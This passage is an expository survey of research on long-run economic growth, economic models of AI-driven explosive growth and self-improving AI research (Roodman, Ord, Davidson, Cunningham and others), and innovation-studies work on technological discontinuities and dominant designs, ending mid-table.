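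Roodman used the estimate to simulate thousands of alternative histories, all starting with the output of 10,000 BCE. The economy explodes before 3000 BCE in one of them and still hasn't exploded by 5000 CE in others. Actual history mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations, and the median explosion comes in 1527. Starting from the output of 2019 instead moves the median to 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. The chance that no explosion ever comes is about 1 in 10^69.

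Roodman had hoped that randomness would make infinite output merely possible, but his model makes it almost certain. He does not take this as a forecast, since infinite output is physically impossible. The range of 16 years also assumes that the model has the right structure, which is the main thing in doubt. He describes the exercise as an outside view, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's term for a forecast based on how similar cases turned out rather than the details of the present one. The inside view is that growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less, because population growth is slowing and poorer countries have less catching up left to do. Roodman thinks the conflict between the two should make us less sure of the inside view.

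Roodman also tested the model by fitting it to the data up to a given date and checking how unusual the next figure was. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of what the model predicted from earlier data, and the figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th. All four figures since 1990 have been unusually low. If the model were correct, the results would be spread evenly, with no runs of high or low values. He concludes that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past, and that his model isn't flexible enough for an event as large and sudden as the Industrial Revolution.

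If we ignore the shocks and δ, an explosion in 2047 requires output to have been growing by about 6.5% a year in 2019. A doubling between 2000 and 2019 means growth of less than 4% a year. The 2047 estimate therefore depends on a return to a trend that the world economy had already been below for some time.

### Fits by physicists and world-system researchers

Other researchers who have fitted explosive curves to the long-run data include the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette (2001) and Andrey Korotayev (2007), who studies the world as a single social system. In *Mathematical Analysis of the Historical Economic Growth*, Nielsen (2015) found that world and regional output tended to follow hyperbolic curves. He looked for a takeoff from stagnation to growth and found none.

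Roodman complains that most work in this tradition, including Johansen, Sornette and Korotayev's, doesn't describe its methods precisely and evidently gives no standard errors. Without standard errors, we cannot tell whether the data rule out a different date or even steady growth. Von Foerster and his co-authors did give a margin of error, but fitting such curves by eye shows how loosely the data can constrain them. *End of the world in 2026?*, an online demonstration of the 1960 equation, fits the data reasonably well with population reaching infinity in about 2100 and a slightly larger exponent.

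Roodman also objects to how people judge a good fit, because any curve matches any data if we call the gaps errors. A proper test requires specifying in advance what those errors should look like, for instance that one year's error doesn't predict the next. If a curve is too low for fifty years in a row, its shape is wrong, however small the average gap. The only earlier paper he found that applied this standard was Kremer's, but its method did not let shocks carry forward into later growth.

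### Garfinkel's case against a steady trend

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel questioned whether there was a trend to fit. He examined the Hyperbolic Growth Hypothesis, his name for the claim that the economy's growth rate rose in proportion to its size from the beginning of farming until the twentieth century. He compared it with the alternative that growth changed once, in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution.

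He found very little support for the hypothesis. Growth clearly did speed up around the Industrial Revolution, but almost nothing indicates that this continued an older pattern. Most of the estimates for earlier periods are extremely unreliable, and most don't show a clear hyperbolic pattern even if we accept them. The datasets with the best empirical basis, some of them archaeological, weakly conflict with the hypothesis. He also thinks Kremer's model overstates how much innovation contributed to early growth. In the comments on his post, he added that farming societies probably grew largely by clearing land, spreading crops and accumulating draught animals.

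If Garfinkel is right, the past gives us less reason to expect another acceleration, because we can infer little from a single transition about whether there will be a second. We would have more reason to expect one if growth had been accelerating for ten thousand years, since that trend might resume.

Roodman replied that Garfinkel had tested the wrong value of B. B equals 1 when the growth rate is proportional to size, as in the work of Kremer and von Foerster, but growth explodes for any B above 0. Roodman's own estimate is about halfway between 0 and 1. He suggested that a paper that rejects only B = 1 should be titled "Was Kremer (1993) wrong?"

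He is right about the mathematics, but the older data don't clearly pass his test either. Garfinkel reported in the same discussion that when he used only population estimates up to 1700, the exponent B was between roughly −0.2 and 0.5. This range excludes 1 but includes 0, which corresponds to steady exponential growth. Estimates that include the last three centuries give a positive B more easily because growth surged in that period, but they would also do so if growth had been flat for millennia and then jumped once. A positive B is therefore good evidence that growth has risen, but weak evidence that it rose through one continuous process.

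Roodman finds it plausible that growth accelerates in episodes, and he gives significant weight to the possibility that all of them have already happened. But he doesn't accept that episodic growth in itself makes an explosion less likely. Hanson's growth modes, for example, each last a limited number of doublings, and each doubles over a hundred times faster than the one before. If the series continued, output would still reach infinity at a finite date.

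The longest reply to Garfinkel came from Paul Christiano, who expects hyperbolic growth from AI. He argued that a model with three separate exponential periods has more adjustable parameters than Roodman's, so we should prefer it only if it fits much better. It also fits badly after 1500, the period with the best data. He thinks people take the three periods seriously mainly because they have always heard of an agricultural and an industrial revolution.

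Garfinkel answered that a transition lasting several centuries doesn't have to look like the sum of two exponentials, and that global population figures remain partly guesswork even after 1500. Part of the early rise may have come from a single event, the spread of American crops such as maize and potatoes to the Old World. He also thinks foraging, farming and industrial societies grow too differently for us to expect one equation to cover them all. He ended up finding the two accounts about equally plausible. Holden Karnofsky, who worked with Roodman at Open Philanthropy, leans slightly the other way. In *A note on historical economic growth* he calls the data a reasonable but ambiguous fit with accelerating growth.

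### How much the ancient figures can support

Estimates of ancient output are derived mostly from population estimates. Before about 1800 most people lived near subsistence, so researchers can estimate output by multiplying population by a small income per person. Roodman's series begins in 10,000 BCE with four million people at $400 each, or $1.6 billion in 1990 prices. DeLong similarly inferred income from the rate of population growth. Neither method gives evidence of ancient output that is independent of population.

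The population figures come from only a few sources. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones published a widely used set in 1978 and wrote of their method for the early periods, "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Kremer used their estimates from 10,000 BC onward, and DeLong took them from Kremer, as Hanson explains. Hanson, Johansen and Sornette all relied on DeLong. When several of these researchers find a similar pattern, they have often found it in the same numbers. Garfinkel traced Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in an earlier book. In *WEEK 2*, a set of course notes, DeLong (2026) introduces his long-run figures as "extremely rough numbers, guesstimates, and guesses".

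Hanson's growth rate for the hunting mode depends almost entirely on two guesses about population. He starts with about ten thousand people two million years ago, a number that geneticists inferred from modern DNA. Growth from there to four million in 10,000 BC is between eight and nine doublings, or one every 230,000 years, which is the doubling time in his plain sum. The data can't show whether growth in between was steady. In a later blog post, *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson admitted that the data for the forager and early farming eras are "pretty poor".

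For the farming era, much of the evidence for acceleration depends on the population at around the year 1. Christiano illustrates this by supposing that population grew fivefold between then and 1700. At the same rate, it would have multiplied by about 13,000 between 10,000 BC and the year 1. Starting from four million people, it would have reached more than 50 billion, so growth must have been slower in the earlier period.

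But if the estimate for the year 1 is too low, and population only doubled between then and 1500, the same reasoning gives a hundredfold increase before the year 1, to 400 million, which is at least conceivable. A twofold error in one ancient estimate could therefore remove most of the evidence that growth accelerated between the beginning of farming and 1500. Christiano considers an error of this size quite possible and accepts Garfinkel's view of these data, though he still thinks continuous acceleration is the simpler hypothesis.

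Archaeologists have tried to avoid the guesswork by counting radiocarbon-dated remains, assuming that more people leave more behind. These counts show bursts of growth in different regions at different times. Christiano doubts that the counts can track growth rates while people are changing how they live and what they leave behind, and Garfinkel estimated about a one in three chance that the counts are useless for this question.

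Roodman's standard error of 0.05 reflects how far the estimates scatter around his model, so it can't reveal a mistake that they all share. If researchers filled gaps in the estimates with their own ideas about how populations grow, a curve fitted to the estimates will partly recover those ideas.

Even very poor data can show that growth is much faster now than in the distant past. The world's population has doubled about eleven times since 10,000 BCE, from four million people to 8.3 billion, or once every 1,100 years on average. If the starting figure were ten times too high or too low, the average would still be between about 800 and 1,600 years. The world economy last doubled in 19 years, so no plausible correction removes the difference. It is harder to tell whether growth sped up smoothly or in one or two steps, because that depends on growth rates within the farming era, where a single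 bad estimate can change the answer.

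## Economic models of AI that speeds up its own development

Machines can multiply along with output, as people did before birth rates fell. *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (Hanson, 1998, revised 2001) models what this would do to a modern economy. In the model, computers start out expensive, so firms use them only for the jobs where they have the largest advantage over people. People move into the remaining jobs, and their wages rise. As computing gets cheaper, computers take over most jobs, and wages may then fall as fast as computer prices do. According to *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), output in Hanson's model grows by 4.3% a year before the transition. Afterwards it grows at about the rate at which computing improves, which Hanson put at 40% a year.

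Growth in Hanson's model exceeds Davidson's 30% threshold for explosive growth, although no machine in the model improves another machine. The model takes the rate of technological progress as given, and growth speeds up only because firms can build more workers.

Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) called for models of what Hanson had left out. He wanted everyone with a view on the intelligence explosion to draw an explicit curve of how much extra intelligence a given amount of mental work produces, and then to say which curves the known facts rule out. These facts included the evolution of human brains, the progress of chess programs and Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip). He argued, for example, that our ancestors' brains grew several-fold without a matching rise in selection pressure, which counts against steeply diminishing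 returns. But natural selection works very differently from an engineer, and Yudkowsky presented the shape of the curve as an open question. Economists have since proposed their own curves, mostly by adapting Jones's equation for human researchers.

### Replacing researchers with software

Let A now stand for the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much AI work a given amount of computing power can do. Jones's equation, with an allowance for duplicated work, is

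growth rate of A = a·S^λ·A^(−β)

S is the number of researchers and a is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) is at most 1, because teams working at the same time sometimes make the same discovery. As before, β measures how quickly research gets harder. If the number of human researchers is fixed, progress slows as A rises.

Now suppose that AI systems can do this research as well as people. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, analyse this case. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains the central step. The number of AI researchers is the available computing power, C, multiplied by the efficiency of the software, so C·A takes the place of S:

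growth rate of A = a·C^λ·A^(λ−β)

Better software now provides more AI researchers, who improve the software further. If λ is greater than β, the growth rate rises with A even if computing power stays fixed, and A reaches infinity at a finite date. If λ is smaller than β, progress slows even though AI does all the research.

The next table uses two of the values of β that Bloom and colleagues estimated for human research, with λ set to 1. Neither value is an estimate for AI software.

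| β | Where the value comes from | Length of each doubling of A | Result if the first doubling takes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Computer chips | 57% of the one before | A is infinite after about 2.3 years |
| 1 | The borderline | Same as the one before | One doubling a year forever |
| 3.1 | The American economy | 4.3 times the one before | The third doubling takes 18 years |

The equation shows that whether an intelligence explosion follows depends on how fast the remaining improvements get harder to find, although I. J. Good thought one would "unquestionably" follow.

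Ord adds that in a model of efficiency, the amount of AI labour explodes but no system has to be smarter than the first, so the model isn't strictly about an intelligence explosion. He considers it something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent.

### Tasks that cannot be automated

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones examined the assumption that AI does all the work. They treat production and research as collections of tasks that complement one another, so doing much more of one task is of little use without more of the others. As automated tasks become cheap, a growing share of spending goes to the tasks that remain difficult. Economists call this a Baumol effect, after William Baumol, who used it to explain why services such as live music keep getting more expensive.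 Growth then depends on what is essential but hard to improve. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, growth can stay steady even though people end up doing almost none of the tasks.

Erdil and Besiroglu give a formula for how much automation can achieve in such an economy. If a share f of tasks still needs people and machines do unlimited amounts of everything else, output rises by a factor of

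f^((1−ρ)/ρ)

The parameter ρ (rho) is negative when tasks complement one another, and more negative values mean tighter bottlenecks. Estimates of how easily American firms substitute machines for workers imply a ρ between about −1.2 and −0.14.

| Share of tasks left to people | Rise in output when ρ = −1 | Rise in output when no task can make up for another |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4-fold | 2-fold |
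| 25% | 16-fold | 4-fold |
| 10% | 100-fold | 10-fold |
| 1% | 10,000-fold | 100-fold |

The last column shows the worst case. If a tenth of the tasks still need people, everyone can move into those tasks, which then get ten times as many workers as before.

So a bottleneck prevents output from going to infinity but still allows explosive growth for a while. A hundredfold rise within 17 years means average growth of more than 30% a year. However, the formula assumes unlimited machine labour. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that all the world's computing hardware could run at most about 100 million simulated workers, fewer than the 165 million people in the US labour force.

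### Nordhaus's tests

If computers were about to replace most other inputs, national statistics should show signs of it before output explodes. The economist William Nordhaus looked for such signs in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, a 2015 working paper published in 2021. His model depends crucially on how easily information can substitute for conventional inputs. If it can do so very easily, falling computer prices should raise capital's share of national income and the share of computers and software in all capital. Productivity and wage growth should also accelerate.

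Most of the tests were negative. Both shares of capital were rising, but productivity growth was not accelerating, and Nordhaus concluded that a singularity was not near.

His data predate today's AI systems, but a more recent survey of over 5,000 executives is so far consistent with his conclusion. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, report that nine in ten of the executives saw no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment in the previous three years. On average, they expected a productivity gain of 1.4% over the next three. This is evidence against an explosion already under way in the wider economy, but only weak evidence about AI research, which employs few people and could speed up considerably before national productivity figures changed.

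### Three routes to explosive growth

Davidson's 2021 report connected these models to long-run history. If AI lets capital do the work of labour, every important input can again grow with output, as it could before the demographic transition. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, Davidson tentatively put the chance of explosive growth this century at 30% if sufficiently advanced AI is developed.

Erdil and Besiroglu think the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 are about even. Their definition of explosive growth, slightly stricter than Davidson's, requires world output to exceed its previous peak by 30% within a year, so a rebound after a disaster doesn't count. They describe three ways AI could cause explosive growth.

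**Increasing returns.** When AI can replace workers, higher output pays for more machines, AI workers and research. One estimate based on Bloom and colleagues' data is that 1% more research effort eventually yields about 0.32% better technology. Growth then becomes hyperbolic if 1% more machines and AI workers raise output by at least 0.68%. Land and other fixed inputs could therefore account for almost a third of production without preventing hyperbolic growth.

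**A fast-growing digital workforce.** This argument doesn't require technological progress. If running an AI as capable as a human worker takes as much computation as a human brain, estimated here at 10^15 operations a second, such a worker would cost about $15,000 at 2023 hardware prices. Output would grow by more than 30% a year if people saved and invested at least 20% of it, a normal rate for a rich country. If the brain performs ten times as many operations, the cost would be $150,000, and the economy would have to invest everything it produces to grow that fast. But hardware prices had been halving about every two and a half years, and if that continued, the cost would fall to $15,000 in a little over eight years.

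Automating most tasks within a decade or two could produce the large gains in the table above as a one-time jump, even if growth returned to normal afterwards.

One weakness of the second argument is that a larger workforce doesn't by itself make anyone richer. If population and output both double, output per person is unchanged. But if the added workers are AIs, the number of people stays roughly constant, so each person would have to consume far more. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that giving everyone the living standards of the wealthiest residents would multiply output enormously without any new technology. They still think explosive growth would be much harder if AI could not also speed up research.

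They also examine nine objections. The ones that leave them most uncertain concern regulation, inputs that accumulate slowly (such as land and energy), the economic value of superhuman ability, and the pace of automation.

Governments could slow AI by restricting large training runs, requiring human supervision in courts and hospitals, or enforcing copyright on training data. Large data centres are hard to hide, which makes such rules easier to enforce. But algorithms and chips keep improving, so a given capability needs less hardware over time, and the human brain shows that very little is needed in principle. Erdil and Besiroglu expect AI regulation to be more like nuclear arms control, which slowed proliferation without stopping it, than like the regulation of nuclear power. They think regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth.

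Their historical example is England's ban on exporting machinery and on the emigration of skilled workers. Smugglers evaded the ban from the 1780s to the 1840s, when the government gave it up. But England was trying to keep a technology to itself while using it as fast as it could. The case shows that technology leaks across borders, but it is weaker evidence of what happens when governments or voters want to slow its use at home. Cunningham and colleagues do cite a report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

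### Feedback between sectors

Better AI software helps design chips, and better chips can run more AI. Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek modeled these connections in 2026. In their semi-endogenous model, ideas get harder to find in every sector, but progress or automation in one sector can raise the productivity of research in the others. Higher output also funds more research.

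Technologies that improve each other can accelerate together even if none could alone. Suppose that a 1% improvement in software raises the yearly additions to software by 0.6% and to chip technology by 0.5%, and that a 1% improvement in chips raises the additions to chip technology by 0.6% and to software by 0.5%. Neither technology's growth rate could keep rising alone, because 0.6 is less than 1. But when both are 1% better, the additions to each rise by 0.6% + 0.5% = 1.1%, so both growth rates rise. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the general condition is that the dominant eigenvalue of a matrix containing all these effects exceeds 1. In this example, it is 1.1.

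Davidson and colleagues ran a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress. When AI did all software research and only 5% of the research tasks in other sectors, output went to infinity within six years. They also found that bottlenecks do not prevent this if automation advances fast enough. The simulation assumes that AI can already do all software research, so it does not predict whether or when AI will reach that point.

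This result gives research a larger role than some economists do. In their literature review, Trammell and Korinek find that automating production alone, so that machines can build more machines, would dramatically raise growth in every kind of model they consider. Automating research would speed up the change but might not cause it without automated production. The two results are compatible because the feedback through output in the 2026 model also needs AI to make the economy more productive.

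The research institute Forethought estimated the strength of three loops separately, before Halperin and Houlden's mathematics was published. It put the chance that better software alone could sustain accelerating progress at about 50%. It gave higher estimates for the two loops that involve factories, about 65% for better chip technology and about 80% for producing more chips.

Even a short-lived software explosion could bring a lot of progress. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimated a 60% chance that, once AI can fully automate AI research, such an explosion would compress more than three years of progress at the current pace into one year.

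### How long each round of improvement takes

All these models treat improvement as continuous. In practice, a company has to design and train a model before using it to design the next one. Ord calls the time each round takes the "generation time" and shows that it determines whether growth can be hyperbolic.

Suppose that each generation takes six months and adds the square of the current capability. Capability that starts at 1 rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442 after two and a half years. In the continuous version, capability becomes infinite after six months. No rule of this kind with a fixed generation time can make capability infinite at a finite date, because only finitely many generations fit into any finite period and each adds a finite amount.

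Speed can become infinite in a finite time if each generation of AI takes sufficiently less time to develop than the one before. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described such a case in 1985. If AIs that do research double the speed of computers in two years, they then run twice as fast themselves, so the next doubling takes one year. Each later doubling also takes half as long as the one before, and speed reaches infinity after four years in total.

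Ord's theorem says that growth reaches infinity at a finite date only if both of the following are true:

- The generation times add up to a finite total, however many generations there are.
- The improvements add up to an infinite total.

Neither condition can compensate for the other. If the nth generation takes 1/n years, the total time is infinite, however large the improvement in each round. If it takes 1/n^1.01 years, the total time is finite, and an improvement of 1/n in each round is enough.

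Generation times cannot plausibly shrink to zero. An AI may redesign the software tools around a model in seconds, but training a new model takes months, and a new method of making chips can take decades. Ord therefore thinks a likely path starts with exponential progress at the pace of human research, which becomes superexponential as AI shortens each generation. Once generations cannot get any shorter, progress would become exponential again at a much faster rate, and eventually level off.

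This makes infinite growth less likely, but progress could still be worryingly fast. In the six-month example, the system improves by a factor of three million in two and a half years without a singularity. Ord notes that if AI only made research ten times faster, each year would bring a decade of progress.

### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that people who predict an intelligence explosion are making an extraordinary claim without the very strong evidence it needs. He expects good ideas to become harder to find, some part of the process to become a bottleneck, and physical limits to apply eventually. He adds that large increases in computing power have often produced only modest improvements in performance.

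The economic models already include the first two difficulties. If ideas get harder to find, β is above zero, but an explosion requires only that β is below λ. Bottlenecks change how far and how fast AI can take over tasks, as in the table above. Physical limits mean that growth must end eventually, but not necessarily soon. If AI software could become a million times more efficient before it reached a limit, its efficiency could double about twenty times.

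His point about performance raises a measurement problem. As the computing power of chess programs grew exponentially, their Elo rating, the standard score for chess players, rose roughly in a straight line. But Ord points out that Elo is a logarithmic scale, so the same programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent grew exponentially. Neither scale measures how much a better AI would contribute to AI research, which we would need to know to make an argument about self-improvement.

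Thorstad's demand for evidence is harder to answer. The models' results depend on the values assumed for certain quantities, and until recently nobody had measured the most important of these quantities inside an AI company.

### The first estimates of feedback strength

Cunningham and colleagues made a rough attempt in September 2026. They asked whether AI progress is in what they call self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that it would keep speeding up without any more human researchers or computing power. (They reserve "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that reach infinity in finite time, a narrower meaning than Good's.) The condition is that the product of three quantities exceeds 1:

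return to research × effect of AI capability on research effort × effect of better algorithms on AI capability > 1

Each quantity is an elasticity, the percentage by which one thing rises when another rises by 1%. The return to research is λ/β in the notation above. The paper estimated the three quantities as follows.

1. **The return to research is about 1.** Algorithms had been getting about three times as efficient each year, while the inputs to research, such as staff and computing power for experiments, also grew about threefold a year.
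2. **The effect of better algorithms on capability is about 6.5.** The authors measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. They used the relationship between computing power and this score, on the assumption that better algorithms have the same effect as more computing power.
3. **The effect of capability on research effort is unknown.** For the product to exceed 1, it has to be more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15. One more point on the index would have to make research at least 15% more productive.

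They then compared this threshold with recent experience. Claude Opus 4.8, a model from the AI company Anthropic, scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's engineers later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have taken roughly a ninefold gain, so the feedback appears too weak for self-sustaining acceleration.

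The 9% could be too high or too low. The engineers' estimate is self-reported and, according to the paper, very likely exaggerated. Engineering is also only one part of research, so a fourfold gain in engineering raises total research effort less than fourfold.

But 9% is an average over a period in which the effect was probably rising. If the gain was 1.5-fold after the first ten points and rose to fourfold over the last six, recent progress would have added 18% per point, which is above the threshold. The authors say that the effect is increasing and that their model doesn't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. They also left out the feedback through revenue and investment, because they expect it to be slower.

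In a 2026 note for METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, two of the researchers called the calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out a rapid and extended acceleration. The 9% figure and the six-year simulation are in some tension, but they describe different situations. Cunningham and colleagues estimated how much AI helps now, while Davidson and colleagues calculated what would happen once AI did all software research.

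Crossing the threshold would not guarantee an explosion either. Ord shows that a measurement over a limited range can neither confirm nor exclude an explosion, because returns can rise or fall later. The acceleration could be temporary, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. If AI improves only one of two necessary components, the other eventually limits progress. And software that already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency can at most double its efficiency.

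### The quantities in dispute

Much of the disagreement is about the return to research. Cunningham and colleagues used an estimate that algorithms for the main phase of training become three times as efficient each year. They also cite an estimate of tenfold a year for the whole process of building a model. With the tenfold figure and everything else unchanged, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, so the reported 9% would exceed it. But research inputs may have grown faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI, for example, said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

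People who expect an explosion also tend to think that clever researchers can make progress with fewer experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research computing power in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. If every new idea needs a large experiment, millions of AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for computing power. Two of those colleagues, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, had tried in 2025 to estimate how far extra labour can replace experiments, but their results were inconclusive.

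Better algorithms may also need larger computers to be useful. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that algorithmic progress had been about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. In an extreme version of this pattern, better algorithms would stop helping until a company bought more computing power, so an explosion in software alone would be impossible. But Cunningham and colleagues point out that researchers may have found algorithms that suit large computers because computers were growing. With a fixed amount of computing power, researchers might have looked for different ones.

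Even if AI research accelerates, the rest of the economy may not. AI learns most easily in areas where a computer can check the answer, such as programming and mathematics, and AI research involves many such tasks. Cunningham and colleagues therefore consider an acceleration in these narrow abilities more likely in the near term than a broad one. World output would grow explosively only if the gains carried over to work that is harder to check, or if companies could automate so much of the remaining work that it no longer limited production.

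AI companies could measure several of these quantities. Ord suggests that regulators require them to report their generation times. Cunningham and colleagues propose an experiment in which a company gives its research teams random amounts of labour and computing power and compares their progress. A simpler alternative would be to ask research managers how much faster their work would advance with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both.

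## Technological discontinuities in innovation studies

Technology rarely advances smoothly within individual industries, although growth models usually treat it as one steadily rising quantity. Field (1994) observes in *French Optical Telegraphy, 1793-1855* that technological change contributes fairly steadily to total growth but is often highly discontinuous within single sectors. The methods for producing a good or service may hardly change for decades, or even centuries, until a breakthrough replaces them, sometimes without much warning. A period of consolidation follows.

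Innovation scholars use "technological discontinuity" to mean a new design or process that departs from the previous one and sharply improves cost or performance. Forecasters use "discontinuity" more narrowly, for a jump far above a past trend. Innovation scholars care more about how these changes affect companies, and some that ruined companies involved no jump above trend.

### From rival designs to a dominant design

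In the 1970s, the management scholars William Abernathy and James Utterback described how innovation changes as an industry ages. Utterback, in *Innovation and Industrial Evolution in Manufacturing Industries*, contrasts this approach with an older, linear view, in which a company has a technology, invests in it and brings it to market. The model has three phases:

- **Fluid.** Companies offer very different products because nobody knows yet what customers want. Most innovation concerns the product, and production depends on skilled workers and general-purpose tools.
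- **Transitional.** One design wins most of the market. Companies now compete to make it cheaply, so innovation shifts to the production process.
- **Specific.** The product and the specialised equipment that makes it fit each other so closely that changing either is expensive. Most innovation consists of small improvements.

The design that wins, called the dominant design, is the set of features that makers and buyers come to take for granted. Early car buyers, for example, could choose between steam, electric and petrol vehicles, but later almost everyone bought a petrol car with an enclosed steel body.

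Small improvements can add up to a lot. In a 1978 article, "Patterns of Industrial Innovation", Abernathy and Utterback followed the light bulb from 1909, when the tungsten filament was already in use, to 1955. The price of a 60-watt bulb fell from $1.60 to 20 cents, and its light output rose by 175%. Buyers got about 22 times as much light per dollar spent on bulbs, an improvement of about 7% a year with no change in the basic design.

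In *Technological Discontinuities and Dominant Designs*, Anderson and Tushman (1990) extended this life cycle into a repeating one. A discontinuity begins an "era of ferment", in which the new technology competes with the old one and rival versions of it compete with each other. The era ends when one design becomes dominant, and companies then refine that design until the next discontinuity. They tested the model on the histories of cement (1888–1980), glass (1893–1980) and minicomputers (1958–1982).

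A single standard, or dominant design, generally followed each discontinuity unless patents played a significant part. Sales always peaked after the dominant design emerged. The original breakthrough never became the dominant design, which lagged behind the best performance available at the time. This is plausible because most buyers want something reliable and affordable rather than the most advanced machine. These findings also mean the first company to make a breakthrough may not be the one whose version takes over the market.

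Anderson and Tushman also expected most of a technology's lifetime improvement to come outside the era of small refinements. The light bulb is a reason for caution about this expectation, since it improved a lot after its basic design had settled.

Utterback and Fernando Suárez used the life cycle to explain why some firms die while others survive, according to the entry for *Innovation, competition, and industry structure* on AcaWiki, a wiki that summarises academic papers. In their account, many companies enter an industry while its designs are still varied, and many leave once a dominant design has emerged.

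Establishing that the dominant design causes the change is harder. Murmann and Frenken (2006) reviewed the empirical studies and concluded that researchers must solve several conceptual and empirical problems before they can determine the precise causal role of dominant designs. An obvious difficulty is that we usually recognise a dominant design because its rivals have disappeared, so we can't treat their disappearance as independent evidence that the design mattered.

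### Cement kilns, airliners and minicomputers

The best-known study of technological discontinuities is Tushman and Anderson's "Technological Discontinuities and Organizational Environments" (1986). It covers American cement makers, airlines and minicomputer manufacturers from the start of each industry to 1980.

To identify discontinuities, Tushman and Anderson chose one measure of performance for each industry and followed the best equipment or product in use:

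- **Cement:** the daily output of the largest kiln
- **Airlines:** the number of seat-miles that the most capable aircraft could provide in a year
- **Minicomputers:** the speed of the fastest machine's processor

These measures mostly rose in small steps. Tushman and Anderson counted an innovation as a discontinuity if it advanced the frontier dramatically.

They then asked how each discontinuity affected the skills companies already had. A competence-destroying change makes existing knowledge much less valuable. For example, when the rotary kiln reached the American cement industry in the 1890s, experience with upright kilns was of little help in running one. A competence-enhancing change lets companies build on what they know. Longer rotary kilns, for instance, produced far more cement but relied on the same kind of expertise.

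Whether a change counts as competence-destroying depends on whose skills we consider. AcaWiki's *Technological discontinuities and organizational environments*, a summary of the 1986 paper, notes that the study looked at airlines rather than aircraft manufacturers, and found no competence-destroying change in the airline industry. Jet engines made much of what piston-engine builders knew obsolete, but airlines could keep using their routes, staff and booking systems.

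To measure the effects, Tushman and Anderson compared conditions before and after each discontinuity. They used errors in published demand forecasts as a measure of uncertainty, sales growth as a measure of how much business the industry could support, and the entry and exit of companies as one sign of turbulence. The main results were:

1. Demand grew faster after a discontinuity, but also became harder to predict.
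2. New companies introduced the competence-destroying changes, and turbulence increased afterwards.
3. Established companies introduced the competence-enhancing changes, and turbulence decreased.
4. These effects became weaker with each successive discontinuity.
5. Companies that introduced a major change grew faster than the others.

The contrast between the two types of change is intuitive, but it comes from few cases. The airlines had no competence-destroying change, so the evidence about such changes comes from at most two industries. The last result doesn't show that innovating made companies grow, since well-managed companies may have been more likely to innovate.

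Later researchers asked why some established companies do well even when a change makes their technical skills obsolete. Rothaermel and Hill (2005), in *Technological Discontinuities and Complementary Assets*, focused on the other assets a company needs to sell a new technology, such as factories, distributors and sales staff. They expected the established industry to decline if any newcomer could buy these assets, and to benefit if the assets were specialised and hard to copy. For example, a small biotechnology company may discover a drug but still need a large drug company to run clinical trials and sell it to doctors.

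### Paradigms and trajectories

In "Technological Paradigms and Technological Trajectories" (1982), the economist Giovanni Dosi proposed an explanation for why long periods of steady improvement alternate with breaks. He borrowed from Thomas Kuhn, the historian who described science as long periods of normal work within a shared framework, interrupted by revolutions.

A technological paradigm, in Dosi's sense, is a pattern for solving a selected set of problems with particular scientific principles and materials. It determines which problems engineers consider worth solving and what they count as progress. A technological trajectory is the path of improvement that results from normal problem-solving within a paradigm. In electronics, for example, engineers who worked with vacuum tubes tried to make better tubes. Once they adopted semiconductors, they tried to fit more and smaller components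 on a chip.

Continuous progress is therefore movement along a trajectory, and a discontinuity is a change of paradigm. Dosi argued that demand alone can't explain such changes, because buyers can't order a technology whose scientific basis doesn't yet exist. Science opens up possibilities, and economic and institutional pressures select among them. A paradigm also blinds engineers to alternatives outside it, which Dosi called the exclusion effect. We should therefore expect specialists to be good at forecasting progress along the current trajectory but bad at forecasting discontinuities.

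The account is less useful for measuring breaks. Dosi gives no numerical criterion for when a trajectory ends and a new paradigm begins. A new paradigm may also start out worse than a mature one, and he doubts that anyone could reliably compare the two in advance.

### New arrangements of familiar parts

Some companies failed when a change looked minor even to their own engineers. Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark explained this in a 1990 paper on "architectural innovation", which changes how a product's parts work together but not the basic ideas behind the parts. They distinguished knowledge of the components from knowledge of how they fit together, which gives four types of innovation.

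| | Connections between parts stay much the same | Connections between parts change |
|---|---|---|
| **Basic ideas behind the parts stay the same** | Incremental: a ceiling fan gets a better motor | Architectural: a ceiling-fan maker faces competition from small portable fans |
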